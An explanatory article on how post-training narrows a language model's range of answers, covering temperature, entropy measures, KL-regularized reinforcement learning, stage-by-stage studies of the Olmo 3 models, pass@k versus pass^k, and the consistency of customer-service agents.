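# When narrowing a language model's range of answers helps users and when it harms them

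## How a model's range of answers is measured and narrowed

A language model generates its response to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The probabilities of all the possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. Training and settings both change this distribution, and a change narrows it when it puts more of the probability on fewer distinct answers.

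Whether narrowing is welcome depends largely on the prompt. If a user asks for the product of 17 and 24, the only right answer is 408, and any probability the model assigns to other answers is a chance of error. A request for a metaphor about time has no single right answer, and a model that always compares time to a river gives every user the same metaphor, even if it is a good one.

People who build on these models see a narrower range of answers as dependability, because their software keeps behaving the same way. Strictly, this is only consistency, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is also consistent. Critics think a narrower range makes a model poorer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models amplify the dominant patterns in their training data and drop the rare ones, and that this harms minorities first and eventually impoverishes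 everyone.

### Temperature and the effective number

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it samples an answer. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, a model might have three candidate answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 the software squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the probabilities flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, only the most probable answer, called the mode, is left. A real model samples token by token, so the sharpening acts hundreds of times over a long response. A related setting, top-p, removes the least likely candidates. With a top-p of 0.9 and T = 1, the software keeps the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities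 add up to at least 0.9, which excludes the third answer.

A single number for the spread is useful here. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ p ln p

and the exponential of H is the effective number: how many equally common answers would give the same spread as the observed mix. Four equally likely answers have an effective number of 4. The mix of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90 and so an effective number of about 2.5, which falls to about 1.8 at temperature 0.5. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use a sister measure. They take the probability that two independent responses coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, and invert it. By that count the same mix goes from 2.2 effective choices to 1.5, since squaring gives rare answers less weight.

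Either count depends on which responses are treated as the same answer. "Time is a river" and "Time is a river that carries us" are different strings but arguably express the same idea. Users care about functional diversity, meaning differences that matter for the task. For long texts, researchers mostly approximate it with automatic similarity scores, which have their own problems.

Temperature used to be the obvious setting to change for more or less varied answers, but developers can no longer change it on several current commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets a non-default temperature or top-p returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and can do so on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's reference page for *Create chat completion* states that support for such parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.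 When developers can't change these parameters, the range of answers depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

### Four levels at which variety can disappear

Rios-Sialer notes that the literature uses "mode collapse" loosely for many different phenomena. The term is best kept for narrowing so strong that other valid answers almost never appear, and even then, whether one finds them can depend on where one looks.

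Variety can be missing within one response, as when an answer to a disputed question gives only one position. It can also be missing across repeated responses from one model (within-model similarity) or across different models (between-model similarity). The people who use the models can end up with more similar works, words or ideas (homogenization). Variety can be present at one level and missing at another. A model might list five metaphors in every response, but the same five each time. Two models can also each give a narrow range of answers without resembling each other. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that, with one style of prompt, a Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of samples, while an OLMo model compared it to a thief in 85%.

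Narrowing across users is the hardest kind for an individual user to notice. Someone who asks once gets one answer and cannot tell whether the model gives it 1% or 99% of the time. The similarity becomes visible only when someone compares the work of many people.

### How post-training narrows

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, usually starts with imitation (supervised fine-tuning). Developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. This moves the output distribution towards the answers of the people or models that wrote the examples, and if there were few such sources, the range narrows towards theirs. Some of the models tested in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) had learned from example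 answers that all came from one older OpenAI model.

Training a model to imitate varied answers does not necessarily narrow its range. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers that people gave in three large social surveys. They calculated a collision ratio, which is how often two of a model's responses to the same prompt match, divided by how often two human responses do. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the humans. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 against the survey respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

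They show mathematically why the excess of collisions can be positive or negative. Averaged over many training runs, it has three parts. Variation between runs and the squared average error both add to the excess, making the answers more concentrated. The third part depends on how the average error lines up with the answers that are common in the target, and it can be negative and outweigh the other two. They also prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the model, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. This bound is loose, especially for the prompts with the most good answers. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. If the human answers amount to 10 effective choices, the model must then offer at least 5, but if they amount to 100, the bound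 guarantees only about 9.

After imitation comes preference training. People or other models compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to give each response y a score r(y), and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Pursuing reward alone is a recipe for very few answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the collapse to the objective itself, even where several outcomes are about equally good, and treats the usual diagnosis of too little exploration as incomplete. Developers commonly add a penalty for leaving the starting model, whose distribution is p_ref, and maximize

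expected r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives ln p(y) = ln p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant for every response. The optimum is therefore

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the rewards multiply these probabilities by e¹⁰, e⁹ and e⁵, and rescaling gives about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.002. The table shows the same case with other values of β, and one where two answers earn the same reward.

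| Rewards | β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 1.6 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | 1.3 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | 1.9 |

Answers A and B differ in reward by a tenth of a point, which a human rater might put down to taste. At a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds between them by e, from 5:3 to about 4.5:1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of a low setting, the same tenth of a point multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, which leaves effectively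 one answer.

The last row of the table matters for tasks such as mathematics, where a checker gives every correct answer the same score. The ratio of two probabilities at the optimum is the starting ratio times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so A and B keep their odds of 5:3. A correct answer that starts out 500 times rarer than the usual one stays 500 times rarer, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore see the loss of variety as the natural result of optimizing the stated objective correctly. A small change to the rewards can remove the imbalance. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × ln(5/3), or about 0.05, makes B as likely as A.

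*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with some probability in the starting model keeps some at the optimum. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. Answer C still has a probability of 0.002, yet a user who asked a hundred times would have about an 80% chance of never seeing it.

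A real model may also be unable to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case for rewards that only mark an answer valid or invalid. Which of two reachable models is closer to the optimum depends on the difference in their distances from the base model and the difference in their shares of valid answers, with the second difference divided by β. Suppose a varied model is valid 95% of the time at a distance of 0.5 from the base model, and a repetitive one is valid 99% of the time at a distance of 5. The repetitive model is closer to the optimum when β is below about 0.009. With a weak penalty, a few percentage points of validity can outweigh any amount of variety. This is a qualitative prediction from theory, and it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs in practice.

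### Does post-training create the convergence or reveal it?

Either the starting distribution or the reward in the formula could narrow a model's answers. Researchers have disagreed about which contributes more since 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words, with many single tokens above 99% probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean to 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

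Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became incoherent before it strayed far from the stock reply. The favoured token was so much more probable than the others that a temperature high enough to reduce the gap also let in nonsense. Rios-Sialer likewise reports that higher temperature adds incoherence more than novelty. janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training described above, but then added a correction saying that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples.

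A 2023 rebuttal, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, did not show the spike at 97, and that the base model did not reliably have higher entropy across several prompts. It suggested that this was because the KL penalty ties the trained model's entropy to that of the model it starts from, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such tie. But the post later acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy and a loss of calibration (the match between confidence and the share of correct answers) after RLHF. One reader objected that next-token entropy could miss some kinds of collapse. An over-trained model might end every story with a wedding party and still have normal next-token entropy, because the events leading to the party can be worded in many ways.

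Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of the training stages. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts by imitation alone and another by imitation followed by RLHF, then drew 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Across different posts the difference was smaller, and a test for contradictions between outputs found no meaningful difference. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, which supports the argument that narrowing can make a model more dependable. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs. A stronger KL penalty, which by the formula should have preserved variety, reduced it further. A finite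 training run may not reach the optimum the formula describes, but on this evidence β is not a reliable way to control variety.

Work from 2026 suggests that much of the narrowing happens before preference training. In August, Fortier and colleagues studied two open model families whose developers release a copy of the model after each training stage. They drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The responses were already strikingly alike after imitation training, before any preference data was used, and later stages made them only modestly more alike. The prompts with the most uniform answers after imitation training were nearly the same as those at the end (rank correlations between stages ranged from 0.87 to 0.99).

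That leaves open whether imitation creates the likeness or reveals it, so they changed the training data. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, just enough to teach the format. The model had a favourite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of those images had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The result for hope was more mixed. Next they added a single metaphor per topic. An image the model already favoured rose to between 48% and 92% of responses when the added metaphor used it, compared with 1% to 12% for the sixth most common image. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison, and about half its responses still used a river.

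They also tested base models with no fine-tuning. When asked only for a completion, the models produced varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, metaphors of time as a river or a thief dominated. The researchers conclude that imitation reveals and amplifies convergence that pretraining already created.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, reached a similar view two months earlier by studying random choices: dice rolls, digits, primes under 50 and a dozen others. They put each task to the models in 100 different wordings. The wording mattered a great deal in a base model, where the most likely digit was 7 under one wording and 1 under another. After imitation training, nearly all the wordings gave the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the base model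 had already produced under some wording. Later stages mostly made that distribution's most likely answers even more likely. A close match is less surprising with a hundred candidates, and the method could not find one for open-ended tasks such as naming a colour. The result still complicates the dispute, because the same training step that reduced the models' range also made their answers consistent when the question was rephrased, which is what the advocates of dependability want.

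"Reveals but does not create" is a little too strong. The sandwich did take hold once Fortier and colleagues repeated it five to seven times in the training data. The favourite image also sometimes changed between stages, so post-training partly determines which latent habit dominates. Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning covered five topics and one base model, and used a data set far smaller than commercial ones. They also suggest that one of their base models, Qwen3, may have converged so readily because its pretraining text included assistant-style material. If so, part of what looks innate in a recent base model could come from earlier chatbots' post-training.

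The data used for post-training also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models stage by stage and found that the same method reduces variety by different amounts depending on the data it is used with. One odd metaphor among a thousand examples does little to change a habit learned in pretraining, but the survey experiments of Skobelev and colleagues suggest that a large body of varied human answers can shift it.

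## Mathematics and code: how much of the lost variety was error

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its range of answers narrows, and no user misses what has gone. A model can also stop giving answers that were correct but unusual. In mathematics and programming, researchers can tell these losses apart because a computer can check each answer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this for the Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

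The study covers 13 checkpoints (copies of the model saved after a stage of training), each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of training that started from it.

The three Think checkpoints write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers first trained this line to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning texts, all from two other models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). They then applied preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The three Instruct checkpoints answer directly. This line started from the Think model after its imitation training and went through the same stages, but with imitation data from more sources. The six RL-Zero checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

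The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested topics. For each prompt, a separate language model converted the responses into vectors representing their meaning, and the researchers averaged the distances between all pairs of vectors. An average near zero means the responses have nearly the same meaning. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over all tasks.

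| Training line | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Both full training lines ended with an effective number of about 1.8 distinct responses out of 16, compared with about 3.4 for the base model. On story prompts, the Think line's wording became more varied while its responses became more similar in meaning. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

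Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output to have their models imitate more than two teachers. The evidence fits this advice but doesn't establish it, since the two lines differ in more than the number of teachers. Still, the Instruct line regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when it moved to broader data. The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, since these models kept their variety partly because training had changed them little. They solved 50% to 61% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

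### Separating removed errors from real narrowing

The researchers mark each of the 16 responses to a problem as correct or incorrect, then compare the loss of variety among all responses with the loss among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the average distance between all responses falls from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. The average distance between correct responses, for problems with at least two of them, falls from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. About 65% of the original drop (0.061 out of 0.094) therefore remains when wrong answers are excluded, and counts as real narrowing. The other 35% counts as removed error.

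The next table gives the same calculation for four tasks, using the distances in the paper's appendix. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a response follows checkable instructions about its form.

| Task | Distance, all responses (base → Instruct) | Distance, correct responses (base → Instruct) | Real narrowing, from these distances | Real narrowing, as the paper's text gives it |
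|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% for mathematics |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |

The two columns are inconsistent for MBPP. The final Think model's figure is 65%, close to the Instruct model's, so the shares for error and real narrowing may be swapped in the text. A separate measure also suggests considerable real narrowing on MBPP. The average structural difference between correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model.

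The tasks differ because the base model's variety came from different sources. On HumanEval, the base model rarely wrote a working program, so most of its variety came from incorrect programs, and the few correct ones were already similar to one another. On IFEval, a response about almost anything can pass if it meets requirements such as length. Correct responses varied nearly as much as all responses did, so removing the incorrect ones could explain little of the lost variety. GSM8K falls between the two.

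The HumanEval figure is the least reliable of the four. The paper gives the base model's accuracy on that test as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, and at either accuracy few problems had two correct programs to compare. Those problems were probably easy. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the base model's correct answers look more alike than they would on the full test, so the method underestimates the narrowing.

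Real narrowing isn't always harmful either. Correct responses to a GSM8K problem all reach the same number, so only their explanations lose variety. This matters to a pupil who didn't understand the first explanation and asks for another, but not to someone who only needs the number. Some researchers call lost variety harmful, while others, including Lake, Choi and Durrett, see it as quality control. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both groups are partly right, and that how far each is right depends on the task.

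They also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They switched the reasoning off by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but the GSM8K answers stayed about as similar (the average distance was 0.051 before and 0.052 after). The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing the format cannot undo it.

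The paper's figures for summaries don't fit this conclusion. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judging model rated them above a reference summary in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2% with reasoning, so some of the recovered variety was probably bad writing.

Stories and contested topics have no answer key, so we can't calculate how much of their lost variety was error. The effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both full training lines, while a judging model chose the trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety and won about half the time. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6.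 The final Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, unlike the final Instruct model's. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of positions or incoherence.

### First attempts, repeated attempts and votes

Training raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K problems from 56% for the base model to 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. First-attempt accuracy is the measure that matters for software that sends each problem once and uses whatever answer comes back. This reliability also helps an agent that repeats the same job many times.

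Given more attempts, the base model catches up. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct responses out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 0.73.

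On GSM8K, every checkpoint, including the base model, reached a pass@16 of 94% to 97%. Post-training had mostly made correct answers more frequent on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. The Instruct line shows the same pattern on MBPP. Its first-attempt accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 23.9% for the base model, but its pass@16 was slightly lower, at 53.2% compared with 54.0%. Pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognize the correct attempt, for example by running tests on a program.

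Majority voting works without a checker. The user, or the user's software, asks the same question several times and keeps the most common final answer. This adds little when the answers are nearly identical. With 16 votes, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.0% to 80.4%, while the final Think model's rose by 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

This comparison makes the harm look bigger than it is. The Think model had little room to improve, and its single attempts still beat a vote over 16 attempts by the base model. A fairer test compares models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by only 7.

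Voting helps only when the correct answer tends to win. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model gives the correct one with probability p, and the user takes five independent votes. The majority is correct if three, four or five of the votes are:

P(majority correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.60 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so accuracy rises to 0.68. With p = 0.40 they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and accuracy falls to 0.32. With more votes, the two accuracies move towards 1 and 0. When there are more than two possible answers, a correct answer with a probability of 0.40 can still win if the errors are spread over many different answers. This helps on mathematics problems, where a model can go wrong in many ways.

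Training that moves probability to a model's most common answer has much the same effect as majority voting, without the extra samples. The user gets the majority answer on the first attempt, whether it is right or wrong.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions, so the most common answer is often wrong. Voting lowered accuracy for every model in the study, from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model and from 8.6% to 6.9% for the final Think model. Accuracy this low suggests that the marking was strict, and the direction of the change probably means more than its size. Post-training also reduced the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts, from 28.5% for the base model to less than 20% for both final models.

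### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

Another possible harm appears when models get hundreds of attempts at each problem instead of 16. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards a response only if its final answer is correct. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised the share of unseen competition problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%.

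Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, because the gains and losses occur on different problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model never solves it.

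A model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems the models solved least often. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

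Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap. A KL penalty did not close it either. It left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128. Kirk and colleagues had seen a similar effect in summaries.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions faster but does not let it solve anything new. They found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, does extend what it can solve. The Olmo results fit this. The Think line, which had imitated two strong reasoning models, gave answers that were far more alike than the base model's, yet it solved 60% of geometry problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50% for the base model. A model's answers can therefore vary less in meaning without reducing the number of problems it can solve.

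Some of the later support is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning lets a model solve essentially no new problems. If the test had 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. But GSM8K is an easy test, and the study also found that much longer training modestly improved reasoning as well as formatting.

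Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k declines but dispute what the decline means. They start from the fact that training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the corresponding pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. Late in training, this concentration is the main effect. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

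The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A larger number of problems were solved by the base model but not by the trained model, which hid the gains in the total. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.5% success rate will fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time.

Their second experiment is better evidence. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, so training could only make the observed wrong attempts less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while a standard method lowered it to 46.7%. On two larger benchmarks the refined method roughly matched the base model, and on one of them its pass@1 was 2.5 points below the standard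 method's. On this evidence, the loss of solvable problems is avoidable, with some loss of first-attempt accuracy, but the case that training greatly expands the set of solvable problems is weaker.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that extra attempts add little when a correct answer is already the most likely one. They help on borderline problems, where the model produces correct answers only rarely. A model that loses those answers is less useful for search, even if its average score improves.

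Researchers have also tested whether training does more than sharpen the base model's distribution. If it doesn't, sharpening that distribution directly should work just as well. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 120 AIME problems by sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. It brought no consistent gain. They then generated responses with the base model but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's 19.3%.

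The combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Much of the trained model's narrowing was therefore unnecessary for its accuracy. One example of this narrowing is its habit of opening with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, but later choices contributed more. The method must run both models at every step, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool, not a practical way to restore variety.

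Sharpening can also let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for it before, without teaching it any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

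In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses a similar distinction to reconcile the two sides. If a base model already finds complete solutions now and then, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the individual skills but cannot combine them, the training can teach it to do so, but only if some attempts succeed and earn a reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to start learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

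In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so post-trained models can do more than reproduce known answers. These proofs don't by themselves test the finding of Yue and colleagues, which compares a trained model with its own base model. Testing it would require counting how often the underlying base models find the same proofs. For a long proof, the count could be zero in any feasible number of attempts, and saying that the base model could have found it would then mean little in practice. The 2025 experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters that answered in a single turn, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and repeated interaction might change the result.

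A wide range of attempts is also most useful on open problems. A mathematician with a reliable proof checker needs only one correct proof and can discard the failures, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is more useful than one that gives the same flawed proof every time.

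## Agents and medical advice: getting the same result every time

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot for a refund usually gets one attempt, and often nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software) that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Two customers in identical circumstances can then get different decisions under the same policy, which could damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

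The case for narrowing a model's range of answers is strongest for agents and medical advice. Aviation regulators require flight software to behave deterministically, because a good average is of little use if nobody can predict which run will fail. Rabanser and colleagues want a similar standard for agents that work unattended. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time may still be useful, because a programmer can discard its bad suggestions. An agent with the same success rate that issues refunds on its own gets about one in ten wrong, with nobody to catch the mistake. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may also have no one to catch a mistake.

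### Success on every attempt

The usual measure of this kind of reliability comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. They defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96.

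τ-bench tests an agent that handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow company policy while it looks up and changes records. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight runs on less than 25% of the tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). The model must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which the average doesn't show.

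Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference. System A has a 0.9 probability of solving each of 100 tasks on every run. System B always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other 10.

| | Average success | All eight runs succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| System B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Narrowing makes failures predictable, so the operator of System B can find the ten bad tasks by running each task once, and then give those tasks to staff. The operator of System A would also see about ten failures, but they would be different ones the next day. However, narrowing also takes away the benefit of retrying, which can help a user of System A but never helps with System B's ten bad tasks.

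Narrowing would not necessarily turn System A into System B. If each task had a single correct answer that System A gave 90% of the time, keeping only the most common answer, as majority voting does, would solve all 100 tasks. Narrowing produces a system like System B when the most common answer is wrong on ten of the tasks.

### How consistent agents were in 2026

Real models can come close to either system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office and customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and the researchers reset the records before each attempt. The table shows how many tasks each of four models solved every time, sometimes or never.

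| Model | Average success | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average. Astra is the better choice for unattended work, because the number of tasks it solved on every attempt was more than three times Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 is better when users can make 20 attempts and recognize a success, because it solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. Compared with the older GPT-5.4, Astra had 103 more tasks that it solved on every attempt and 102 more that it never solved.

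These models differ in many ways, so the table can't show that narrowing in training caused the pattern. Some of the inconsistency also came from outside the agents, because a language model played the user and the researchers counted technical errors, such as a failed connection, as failed attempts.

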